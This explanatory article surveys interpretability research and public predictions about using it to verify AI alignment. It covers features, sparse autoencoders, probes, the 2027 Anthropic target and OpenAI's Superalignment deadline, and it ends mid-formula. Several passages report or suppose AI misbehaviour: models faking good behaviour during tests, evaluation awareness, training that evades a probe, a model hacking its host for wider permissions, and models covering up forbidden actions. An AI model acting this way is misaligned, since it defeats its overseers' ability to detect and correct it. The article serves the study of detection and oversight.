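# Deadlines and Advance Predictions by Interpretability Researchers for Verifying AI Alignment

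## What interpretability is and how to judge a prediction about it

Interpretability is research that explains an AI model's behaviour from its internal computations. One of its main intended uses is checking whether a model is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its developers meant it to have. Since 2022, leading interpretability researchers and the companies that employ them have said publicly what the research would achieve, and sometimes by when. The best-known statement is from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and aims for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

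### Why look inside at all

Most checking of models uses behavioural methods, which are tests that rely only on what a model writes and does, including the written reasoning many models produce before they answer. Such tests make up much of an alignment assessment, in which a developer examines a model for unwanted goals and tendencies, usually before release. Developers publish the test results in a system card, and some also publish a risk report with their argument about how much danger their models pose.

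Behavioural tests can fail to detect deception. Suppose training has left a model with a goal that its developers would remove if they noticed it. If the model can work out that pursuing the goal openly would lead to retraining, it can protect the goal by behaving well during tests, and its results will look just like those of a harmless model. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares such testing to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may be informative, but nobody should rely on them. Evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it may be under test, whether or not it says so, makes the problem worse because the model can then behave differently during tests.

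Amodei conceded in 2025 that nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in truly real-world settings, but that has changed. Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, lists recent misconduct by AI models in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), including cyber exploits against real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Models' written reasoning is also becoming a poorer guide to how they reach their answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning out. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute likewise finds that several of the properties that let an overseer catch a misbehaving system are weakening. Researchers therefore want evidence that does not depend on what a model says or does.

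### Neurons, features and circuits in one example

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces one new token at a time. It has many layers of neurons between input and output. Each neuron is a small unit of arithmetic that combines the numbers it receives into one number, its activation, and passes it on. Researchers can record and overwrite any activation while the model runs, but they don't know what the numbers mean.

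Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model from October 2024, continues the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised the ending from similar sentences in training, and its answer would be identical either way.

If the model does go by way of Texas, something in its activity should stand for Texas, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. Researchers call such a thing a feature: a direction or pattern in a model's internal activity that stands for one concept. ("Direction" because the activations of n neurons make a list of n numbers, and one can draw such a list as an arrow in n-dimensional space.)

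In the simplest arrangement, each concept, such as Texas, would have its own neuron. Early work on language models mostly failed to find this, since a typical neuron seemed to fire for many unrelated things. The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates it with two neurons that hold five concepts, each as a particular pair of activations. If the five concepts are directions spaced evenly around a circle, neighbours are 72 degrees apart, so when one concept is fully active, a reading along its neighbour's direction gives cos 72°, or about 0.31, instead of zero. This interference is tolerable when few concepts are active at once. With more neurons, many more directions can be nearly perpendicular, and these barely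 interfere with each other. In one of Anthropic's toy experiments, a model with 30 neurons had to store 400 features.

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for undoing the overlap. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active features out of a very large list. In its common form it turns the activity x into a long list f of feature strengths, rebuilds an approximation x̂ from that list, and adjusts itself to make this sum small:

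‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ|fᵢ|

The left-hand term penalises lost information, the right-hand term penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Neither term measures meaning, so researchers are betting that the shortest adequate description of the activity will be in terms of concepts. A person or another AI model must then read the texts on which each feature fires and name the feature.

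Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied the Dallas question using a relative of the sparse autoencoder with 30 million features. They found that features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to activate features that promote the word "Austin". This chain is a circuit, a set of connected features or neurons that together carry out one step of a model's computation. The researchers tested it by changing the features' activity. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features from a matching question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The model therefore does go through Texas, but it also uses a memorised shortcut, so both of the original guesses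 were partly right.

Work that tries to reverse-engineer a model's computation in this way is called mechanistic interpretability. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues set a high standard for it in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). They define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

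A probe is a much less ambitious tool. The researcher starts from a concept and trains a simple classifier to detect it in the model's internal activity. For a Texas probe, the researcher collects activations from many texts that involve Texas and many that do not, and looks for the direction that best separates them. In an imaginary model with three neurons, the direction might be (0.8, 0, 0.6). A new text with activations (1.0, 0.2, 0.5) then scores 0.8 × 1.0 + 0 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1, while a text with activations (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) scores 0.2. The researcher sets a threshold somewhere between the two, and texts that score above it count as being about Texas.

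A probe that detects harmful intent instead of Texas would serve as an alarm that takes little compute. Anthropic built a probe for evaluation awareness, and the blog Astral Codex Ten reports that it detected such awareness 8 to 17 percent of the time in tests of Claude Mythos, an early model of that line. But Sharkey and colleagues point out that probes depend on carefully chosen examples and pick up correlations, which may not be what drives the model's behaviour. A more serious problem is that training can defeat a probe. Astral Codex Ten explains that if developers penalise a model during training whenever the probe fires, training can move the concept to a direction that the probe does not cover. Internal evidence therefore stays independent of a model's outward behaviour only as long as nobody trains the model to pass the internal check too.

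Much of this vocabulary is still hypothesis, and researchers challenged part of it in the autumn of 2026. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread its evidence for superposition, and estimates that roughly 90 percent of neurons in one open model have one main function when positive and negative activations are counted separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced a city-to-state-to-capital circuit directly in neurons, without a sparse autoencoder.

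However, a model can be hard to understand even if its neurons are readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. Across one family of open models, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest to about 286,000 in the largest. The idea that a feature is a direction has also been criticized. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) constructed a single direction that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending only on how strongly it is applied. If someone predicts that researchers will have "found the features" by some year, the meaning of "feature" may therefore change before then. This is less of a risk for predictions about what a check will catch.

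### Finding, explaining and ruling out

In a founding paper of mechanistic interpretability, Elhage and colleagues (2021) hoped to explain current safety problems, identify new ones and perhaps anticipate those of future models (quoted in testingthewaters, 2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*). Public statements since then have often failed to distinguish between finding a problem, explaining a known problem and showing that there is no problem.

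Finding means discovering a flaw that the investigators haven't been told about. Researchers practise on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. In an auditing game, one team plants the flaw and other teams try to find it. Amodei describes an exercise like this at Anthropic in which several teams succeeded, some of them making productive use of interpretability tools. This is encouraging, but a team that succeeds with many tools available has not shown which ones it needed. Testing whether interpretability was needed requires a comparison team that studies only the model's behaviour.

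Explaining a flaw starts later, once behaviour has revealed it. Astral Codex Ten recounts a case from the Mythos system card. In testing, the model sometimes tried to hack the computer it was running on to get wider permissions. Anthropic's researchers applied a sparse autoencoder and found that features for security risks and unsafe code were active at those moments. When they blocked these features, the model became more aggressive, apparently because the features also took part in recognising a risk and holding back. The researchers didn't need this finding to discover the hacking, but it is useful to anyone who wants to repair the model. It also shows how far a feature's label can mislead, since these labels suggested that the features drove the hacking.

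Showing that no problem exists is by far the hardest of these jobs. A single example can establish that a model has a flaw, but establishing that it has none requires a claim about every mechanism in the model on every possible input, and current tools cover only a small part of that. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes captured a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. They call their findings "existence proofs". Their diagrams also contain "error nodes", which stand for whatever the replacement features failed to reproduce. Nobody can interpret these nodes, so a hidden goal could go undetected there. According to Amodei, researchers found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but even a small model might contain a billion or more.

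Certainty may be too much to ask, but a partial check is still useful if we know how often it misses. Suppose, with invented figures, that one model in ten has a serious hidden flaw, and that a scan never raises a false alarm but catches only half of the flawed models. After a clean scan, the chance of a flaw drops from 10 percent to about 5 percent (0.05 / 0.95). If the scan catches nine flawed models in ten, the chance drops to about 1 percent. The value of a clean scan therefore depends on the catch rate, which researchers can measure only where they know the right answer. That mostly means testing on model organisms, which are models with deliberately planted flaws. It is uncertain whether planted flaws resemble those that arise by accident in ordinary training. Any promise to detect "most" problems has the same difficulty, because nobody knows how many problems there are in total.

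### Five questions to put to a prediction

Whether a prediction about interpretability can turn out right or wrong depends on the answers to five questions.

1. What exactly does it predict? It should be plain which of the jobs above the speaker has in mind, and for which models.
2. By what date? "Soon" has no end.
3. What result would count as success? This needs a test that someone could actually run, preferably with a number attached.
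4. Who decides? A company that marks its own work may be honest, but it has an interest in the mark.
5. How confident was the speaker? Missing a target one gave even odds is a much smaller error than missing one that one called nearly certain.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records one goal of this kind, dated February 19, 2026, on red-teaming, which means attacking one's own safeguards to find their holes. Anthropic planned to build an in-house method for finding jailbreaks, inputs that get past a model's safeguards, by January 1, 2027. The method was to match or beat the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding jailbreaks, as judged by a report comparing the two sets of findings. Anthropic said it had "moderate confidence". It declared the goal complete on October 6, 2026, after a comparison with bounties that had run from April to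 September. All five questions can be answered for this goal, though not equally well. Anthropic both set the goal and judged the result, and the criterion, whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate", is open to interpretation.

The invented prediction "Within a few years, interpretability will let us catch deceptive models" is worded so vaguely that almost any outcome would fit it. The speaker could count a single success on a toy model as fulfilling it, and after ten years of failure could still ask for a few more years.

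The scorable version is longer and duller:

> By December 31, 2028, an outside institute will train twenty models of the size then in commercial use, ten of them with a hidden flaw. A team with access to the models' internals, but not their training records, will correctly describe at least eight of the ten flaws and will report a flaw in at most one of the ten clean models. A second team, using only behavioural methods, will correctly describe no more than five. The institute will grade and publish the results. I put the chance of this at 60 percent.

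Without a limit on false alarms, a team could catch every flawed model by calling all models flawed. The second team is needed so that success can be credited to interpretability rather than to good questioning. Even this version covers only finding planted flaws, so its author could win the bet and still be unable to certify any real model as safe.

A statement with a date and a clear test can be scored as met or missed. A statement without them is unscorable, a separate result that should not count as a failure and certainly not as a success. Vagueness doesn't prove bad faith, because in a young field the speaker may not know which test is right.

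How to judge a statement also depends on whether it is an aim, a forecast or a hope. An aim is a result that someone undertakes to pursue, a forecast is a claim about what will happen, and a hope is a view of what would be good if it happened. Amodei's essay contains all three. The 2027 target is an aim ("we have a goal"). He makes a forecast when he says he "would bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years. His "long-run aspiration" of a brain scan for models, one likely to detect a wide range of faults, has no date and is closest to a hope. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) also describe an "ambitious hope" of reading a neural network like a computer program.

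If interpretability does not detect most model problems by the end of 2027, Anthropic will have missed an aim. That would not make Amodei's forecast false, because the forecast had a later date and different wording. Someone can commit to pursuing a result without saying it is likely, and may well choose a difficult target because an easy one would not be worth the work. Still, a company that publishes an aim with a year in it invites other people to plan around that year, so missing it would matter. A hope involves no commitment, so one that fails to come true should not be recorded as a broken promise.

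## The hope of listing every feature in a model, 2022 to 2026

In 2022 Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a way to show that a model has no dangerous tendency. Their paper, *Toy Models of Superposition*, is mostly about very small networks, but it discusses safety near the end. If researchers had a complete list of a model's features, they could check it and make statements beginning with "no feature" or "every feature". These statements would cover the whole model, including problems nobody had thought to test for.

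The argument appeared again the next year in Chris Olah's *Interpretability Dreams* (2023). Olah co-founded Anthropic and did much to start mechanistic interpretability. He writes that people want to know something like "a model will never lie", which is a claim about every possible input: for all x, the model's answer to x is not a deliberate lie. Machine learning normally measures averages over a collection of examples, and a model that lies once in ten million conversations still has an excellent average. Testing every input is impossible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different texts of only 20 tokens. But all of those texts go through the same network, and if the network uses a fixed set of features, there may be few enough features to count.

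In superposition, features overlap, so researchers have to disentangle them before they can list them. "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) considered training models without superposition, disentangling the features of ordinary models after training, and combining the two approaches. Anthropic mainly pursued disentangling, using sparse autoencoders.

The argument depends on four claims:

1. A model has a definite, finite set of features.
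2. Researchers can extract all of them.
3. People, or tools that people have reason to trust, can work out what each feature stands for.
4. Dangerous behaviour shows up in the list, as particular features or as combinations of them.

A list that falls short on one of these may still help people find or explain a flaw, but it can't rule anything out.

Olah called the idea a "north star" with "a significant chance of not working", and elsewhere in the essay described it as "vague" and "highly speculative". He gave no date or test for it, so it counts as a hope rather than a prediction.

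### "Engineering rather than science"

By late 2023, listing every feature in a model had begun to look possible. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, announced on October 5, 2023, analyzed a very small language model. One of the model's neurons was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A sparse autoencoder turned a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human rater who did not know which were features and which were neurons found the features much easier to interpret.

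Anthropic presented the work to a wider audience in a company post, *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*. It wrote that it felt, "for the first time", that "the next primary obstacle to interpreting large language models is engineering rather than science". The post is unsigned, so the statement should be attributed to the company rather than to Olah or any other individual researcher.

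The claim has no date and no stated condition that would prove it wrong, so strictly speaking it can't be scored. But calling a problem one of engineering implies that the people working on it know what to build and lack only compute, code and time. If that was right, the method should have worked on large models, and no question of principle should have delayed it afterwards.

The same post hinted at a problem with listing every feature. Researchers choose in advance how many features an autoencoder may use, and Anthropic described this number as a "knob" for setting the resolution, with more features giving a finer view of the model. Adjustable resolution is convenient for examining a model but awkward for making a complete inventory, because the number of items in an inventory should not depend on how closely researchers look.

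### Thirty-four million entries

Less than eight months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested the method on a large model in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They used the version of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model, that customers were then using. They found features for famous people, cities, sarcasm and errors in code. Many features responded to the same idea in several languages and in images, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. The features also affected the model's output. When Anthropic turned up the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

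The team read the model's activity at one place, the residual stream halfway through its layers. The residual stream is the running set of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. The team trained three autoencoders with feature lists of different lengths. Many of the entries were dead, meaning that they did not fire once in a sample of ten million tokens.

| Entries in the list | Share dead | Entries still alive |
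|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 11.7 million |

Making the list eight times longer, from 4 million to 34 million entries, gave only about 4.3 times as many live features. Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the waste. Their definition of a dead feature may also slightly overstate it. A working feature for something that appears on average once in ten million tokens would have a 37 percent chance (1/e) of never activating in a sample of that size, and so of counting as dead.

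Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the model's activity. An autoencoder that always output the average activity would score zero on this measure, and a perfect reconstruction would score 100 percent. So the list of features left up to 35 percent of the variance unexplained. Some of that may be noise, but nobody knew how much.

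Researchers usually can't tell which features are missing from a list, because they don't know what a complete list would contain. London's boroughs allowed a partial check. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all 32 when asked, as well as dozens of streets in many of them, so it clearly had the concepts. In their longest list, Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 percent of the boroughs, which left about 13 without one.

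Much of this happens because training adjusts an autoencoder to lower its average error over a large amount of text. An entry for Paris lowers that error more than an entry for an obscure borough, because Paris comes up more often. Training therefore uses the limited number of entries for common things, and the rarer a concept is, the longer the list has to be before it gets its own entry.

### How much of the list was missing

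Amodei's 2025 figures were over 30 million features found in Claude 3 Sonnet and perhaps a billion or more in even a small model, which puts the fraction found at about 3 percent. That is probably too high. The 30 million seems to include dead entries, since the three lists together have only about 15 million live ones. The longest list has 11.7 million live entries, or about 1.2 percent of a billion, and the fraction would be lower still for a medium-sized model with more than a billion concepts.

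Olah had reached a similar estimate earlier, in a July note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He counted 13 million features, including features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude also knew about small coffee shops and street intersections there, presumably at least a hundred per neighbourhood. That suggested at least a hundred times as many features, or 1.3 billion. The two estimates are not independent evidence, since they come from the same company and partly from the same experiment. Both are also guesses based on what a model knows, and a model might know about a coffee shop without having a separate feature for it.

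If engineers extracted 99.9 percent of a billion features, a million would still be missing. That would be fine for most scientific purposes, but verifying a claim that begins with "no feature" requires extracting every feature.

The missing features would also tend to be the rare ones. Olah compared them to dark matter, suggesting that they might be the vast majority of all features, each so rare that researchers may never be able to identify it without a breakthrough. A dangerous feature could easily be among them, because a goal that a model acts on only in some unusual situation would hardly ever be active in ordinary text. If that situation never occurred in the autoencoder's training text, the autoencoder would have no examples to learn from, however many features it could list. Even a complete account of what the model does on familiar text would therefore not fully support a claim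 about all inputs.

Missing features were one of five hurdles Olah listed in the July 2024 update. Another was cross-layer superposition, in which a feature spreads over several layers so that no single layer contains all of it. A third was that attention heads, which move information from one token to another, may have a superposition of their own. A fourth was interference weights, which are connections between features that exist only because the features overlap in storage and that serve no useful function. The last was zooming out from millions of small parts to an account of what the whole model is doing. Olah added that understanding the network would come after all of these.

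Olah was not discouraged by this. Superposition had seemed the most important problem a year earlier, progress on it had been very significant, and people could work on the remaining hurdles in parallel. But several of those hurdles were not ordinary engineering problems. Nobody knew how to find the rarest features, however much they spent, or how to explain the whole model from its parts. The October 2023 forecast was right that the method would scale to a commercial model but, on any reasonable reading, wrong that the science was mostly finished.

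### Whether there is one list to find

Longer lists add new features, but they also divide old ones. Researchers call this feature splitting. A short list might have one entry for mathematics, where a longer list has separate entries for algebra and geometry, and a still longer one has an entry for triangles. Because of splitting, the number of features depends partly on how many the researchers asked for. If longer lists only added new features, one could hope to list them all eventually.

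A related problem, absorption, causes a feature to miss some of the inputs it appears to represent. It follows from the sparse autoencoder's sparsity penalty, which is λ times the sum of the feature strengths. Suppose a model represents the word "short" with two perpendicular directions of length 1, one meaning "starts with S" and one meaning "the word short". An autoencoder that matched the model would switch on both features at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. But it can instead make its "short" feature point along the sum of the two directions and leave the "starts with S" feature off. The sum has length √2, so the penalty drops to about 1.41λ while the reconstruction is just as good, and training therefore favors this arrangement. The "starts with S" feature then fires on words starting with S, except for those that have their own features.

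Chanin and colleagues observed this in real language models in 2024, using first letters as their test case, and named the effect. The same arithmetic applies to any general concept with a special case. A general deception feature could fail to activate on a specific kind of deception for which the model had developed a separate representation, and someone monitoring only the general feature would miss it.

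Training also starts from random numbers, and Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same model and data found different features when only those numbers differed. When each autoencoder listed about 131,000 features for one part of the open model Llama 3 8B, only about 30 percent matched. Astral Codex Ten likewise says that teams mapping the same AI produced different maps. In 2023, however, Anthropic had found features to be largely universal even between different models. Perhaps the results are compatible, with common features turning up every time and the rest depending on chance.

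The argument can survive disagreement between lists, because in principle a guarantee needs only one list that leaves nothing out. Similarly, one can describe a position on a map completely in miles north and east or in distance and bearing. But disagreement weakens the inference that a feature missing from the list is also missing from the model. If a second training run would have produced a feature for sabotage and the first did not, the feature's absence from the first list is better evidence about the run than about the model.

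The assumption that a feature is a single direction may fail too. In the July 2024 update, Olah discussed features with several dimensions. A model might represent times of the week along a continuous curve, with midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday. If every point on the curve counts as a feature, there are infinitely many. Counting the whole curve as one entry keeps the list finite, but then somebody has to decide which features belong together. Olah was not at all confident that the proposed definitions would last.

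A more basic worry is whether the lists describe the model at all. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Some brain regions seemed to respond because the researchers had not corrected for making so many comparisons at once. Similarly, sparse autoencoders, probes and other interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks, whose weights are still random. These networks have learned nothing, so any patterns the methods find must come from somewhere else, such as the structure of the text.

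The features in Claude 3 Sonnet could still be real. Turning up the bridge feature made the model talk about the bridge, which is hard to explain if the feature had nothing to do with bridges. But a list of sensible-looking entries isn't enough evidence that the features are real. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat each explanation as a statistical estimate, test it against rival explanations, and ask whether the data could single out one answer.

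### Reading the entries

Even a complete list of features would be useful only if its readers could understand it. At one minute per entry, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 8,300 years to read a billion entries, so other AI models will have to do most of the reading. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic already used a model this way in 2024, when they had Claude 3 Opus grade, from 0 to 3, how well a feature's description fitted the text that activated it. Olah had reservations about automating more of this work, because people who rely on AI to audit AI have to ask whether they can trust the auditor, and an untrustworthy auditor might fail in the same cases as the other safety measures. He still thought automation might prove necessary.

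Grading how well a description fits the text where a feature fires measures specificity, which is how reliably the concept is present when the feature is active. A safety check also needs sensitivity, which is how reliably the feature fires when the concept is present, because a feature that never fires by mistake can still miss the concept. Sensitivity is much harder to measure because it requires a large collection of texts known to contain the concept. In the July 2024 update, Turner, Jermyn and Batson had Claude 3.5 Sonnet look through 160,000 snippets of text for each of four concepts, but this found too few examples of the Golden Gate Bridge to use. The features for the other three concepts did not match them perfectly, and Anthropic's researchers found some evidence that several features together represent a broad topic.

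A feature's name can make the feature seem better understood than it is. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of reader's notes on the 2024 paper, objects that researchers name a feature after the texts that activate it most strongly. According to the notes, when the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is active, the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge. The name is accurate for the strong activations, which are the ones people tend to look at.

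Even with a complete and accurately labelled list of features, searching for "deception" would not be enough to find the dangerous ones. Templeton and colleagues found features for lying, power-seeking and backdoors in code, but warned readers not to make too much of them, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. A model needs the concept of a lie to summarise *Othello* or to refuse to help a fraudster. Every capable model will therefore have features for deception, and finding them is almost no evidence that the model is dangerous.

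Elhage and colleagues recognized this in 2022 and had a subtler claim in mind, for example that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits. But that claim is about connections between features, and a billion features can form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs, not counting larger groups. Olah suggested that features may come in families, so an auditor could check a family at a time if most features belong to one. Image models have sets of detectors that differ only in angle or size, and some language models have neurons that fit the pattern "token X in language Y". The evidence came largely from image models, though, and Olah acknowledged that superposition had made similar structure much harder to find in language models.

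The last of the four claims gets the least attention and may be the weakest. More compute or a better kind of autoencoder might conceivably resolve the other difficulties, but it would still be unclear what an auditor should look for in the finished list.

### Back to the neurons

By 2025 enthusiasm for the project was fading. In March, Google DeepMind announced that it was giving mechanistic interpretability a lower priority after disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, as Hendrycks and Hiscott recount in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). In the autumn of 2026, some researchers suggested that disentangling features had been at least largely unnecessary because the neurons were already readable.

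Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped create the view he now rejects. In 2019 he and Olah studied an image-recognition network in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature in the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it, and the example became a standard illustration of superposition. When Cammarata re-examined the example, he found that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons. He attributes the confusing behavior of the network's late layers to ordinary design faults and weak tools. In a network with the same size and training data but later design improvements, he finds 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret.

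Cammarata's 90 percent estimate for language models comes from preliminary audits of an open model, Qwen3-32B. It counts poles, his name for the positive and negative sides of a neuron. Another 7 percent of poles have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. In 2023 an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret only about 1.7 percent of neurons by its most generous measure. Models and tools have improved since then, but the standard has also changed. Cammarata acknowledges that the number depends on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single thing. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". He calls this growth into related territory and counts it as one job, though a stricter judge might not.

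His colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) measured this in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied a mixture-of-experts model, which switches on only some blocks of its neurons for each token. When they silenced the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations in those blocks, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. AI agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons. Given a description, another model was 95 percent accurate at telling passages that made the neuron fire from random ones. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons do have several unrelated meanings.

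At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap reached a similar view by looking at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the Gospel of John. The neuron's output connects these seemingly unrelated subjects, because it makes the model more likely to write "John" in both cases. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which removes another old reason for avoiding neurons. Arora and colleagues had already shown that describing a model's activity takes no more neurons than sparse-autoencoder features.

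The most direct objection concerns model size. inneratom-ai tested 23 open models and allowed each the same 2.9 percent rise in error. Models in the Gemma 3 family, which do not use mixture of experts, needed between 21.5 and 37.9 percent of their neurons on each token, compared with about 8 percent in the model Tigges and colleagues chose. The larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. testingthewaters adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether these techniques would work on those companies' models, whose designs are secret.

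A 2.9 percent rise in average error is also weak evidence about rare behaviour. If a model relied on weak activations for something it does once in a million conversations, silencing them would barely change the average. Olah originally wanted a list of features because averages can miss such behaviour.

If the neuron researchers are right, the first two claims in the argument for a list become almost trivial. Neurons are parts of the model itself, so there is a definite number of them and nobody has to extract them. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 25,600 neurons each, about 1.6 million in all. Two researchers who use different random seeds will still find the same neurons. The list leaves out the attention heads, so it doesn't cover the whole model, but it is far better than any list an autoencoder has produced.

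The other two claims do not get much easier. If 2 to 4 percent of poles are not understood, Qwen3-32B has about 65,000 to 130,000 that are not understood. More importantly, the entries in this list no longer correspond to the things an auditor cares about. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons are recognisably related to the fact. If one fact is spread that widely, a disposition to deceive probably is too. The auditor would have to search for combinations among the hundreds of thousands of neurons that a large model may need on a single token.

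The return to neurons therefore mostly replaces the 2022 hope of listing every feature. Cammarata wants researchers to study neurons and circuits directly, using large numbers of AI agents to run experiments. He explicitly contrasts this with starting from a list of supposed features and trying to extract them all. He is much more optimistic than most of the field about how well people can understand a network this way, but understanding a network well is different from proving that something is absent from it.

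Neurons are already somewhat useful for finding problems. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used them to detect harmful text. This generally worked better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Comparing a model's neurons before and after further training also helped an auditor find behaviours that the training had hidden in the model, though this requires the earlier version of the model. They also tested methods for "unlearning", training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, and found that most appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

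Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same practical direction. Lindsey wrote on December 3, 2026 that the team had historically focused mainly on breaking models down into interpretable components, with the aim of understanding them fully. Over the previous year, Lindsey wrote, its priorities had shifted substantially towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

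## OpenAI's 2023 deadline of four years for solving alignment

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published *Introducing Superalignment* on July 5, 2023. The post announced a new team whose goal was to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". Superintelligence here means AI much smarter than humans, which OpenAI thought could arrive within the decade. Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and its chief scientist, wrote the post and led the team. OpenAI also promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Anthropic's researchers never set a date for the much smaller problem of listing every feature in a model.

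Developers were aligning models by having people judge their answers, and people can't reliably judge the work of something much smarter than they are. OpenAI's answer was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI that would do alignment research itself, and to run it on vast amounts of compute. But somebody would have to make sure that this researcher was aligned before relying on its results. OpenAI planned three steps:

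1. Train it, using other AI systems to help evaluate tasks that people find hard to judge.
2. Validate it, by automatically searching for problematic behaviour and for "problematic internals". The search of the internals was automated interpretability.
3. Test the whole procedure by deliberately training misaligned models and confirming that the methods catch the worst kinds of misalignment.

Automated interpretability was one of two checks on whether the automated researcher could be trusted. It had no deadline or target of its own, so missing the four-year deadline would not by itself show that interpretability had failed.

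Of the five questions, OpenAI answered the one about timing best, since four years from the announcement is July 5, 2027. It was less clear about what it would do by then, because the post never lists the "core technical challenges" it aimed to solve. According to a footnote, OpenAI would have to convince "the machine learning and safety community" that its solution works. Leaving the judgment to outsiders is to OpenAI's credit, but that community includes thousands of researchers who often disagree, and OpenAI specified no poll or threshold. A plain failure would therefore be easy to recognise, but researchers would probably dispute a claim of success. OpenAI also gave no odds of succeeding. It called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and said success was not guaranteed, but described itself as optimistic.

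### Scoring an explanation of a neuron

Eight weeks before the announcement, OpenAI had shown what automated interpretability might look like. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the procedure in *Automated Interpretability*. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 passages and picked the 20 on which a given neuron fired most strongly. They gave GPT-4 these passages with the neuron's activations, and it wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. They then gave a second copy of GPT-4 only the explanation and some text, and it predicted how strongly the neuron would fire on each token, a step called simulation. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations, so a perfect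 simulation scores 1 and a useless one about 0.

One of the neurons fired on "stop" at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". Suppose that GPT-4 explains it simply as "the word 'stop'", and that we test this on two passages, counting each word as one token: "Please don't stop the music" and "The bus stop is closed". The real activation a is 10 on the first "stop" and 0 on the other nine words. The simulated activation s is 10 on both. The averages are 1 and 2, and the score is

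Σ(a − 1)(s − 2) / √(Σ(a − 1)² × Σ(s − 2)²)

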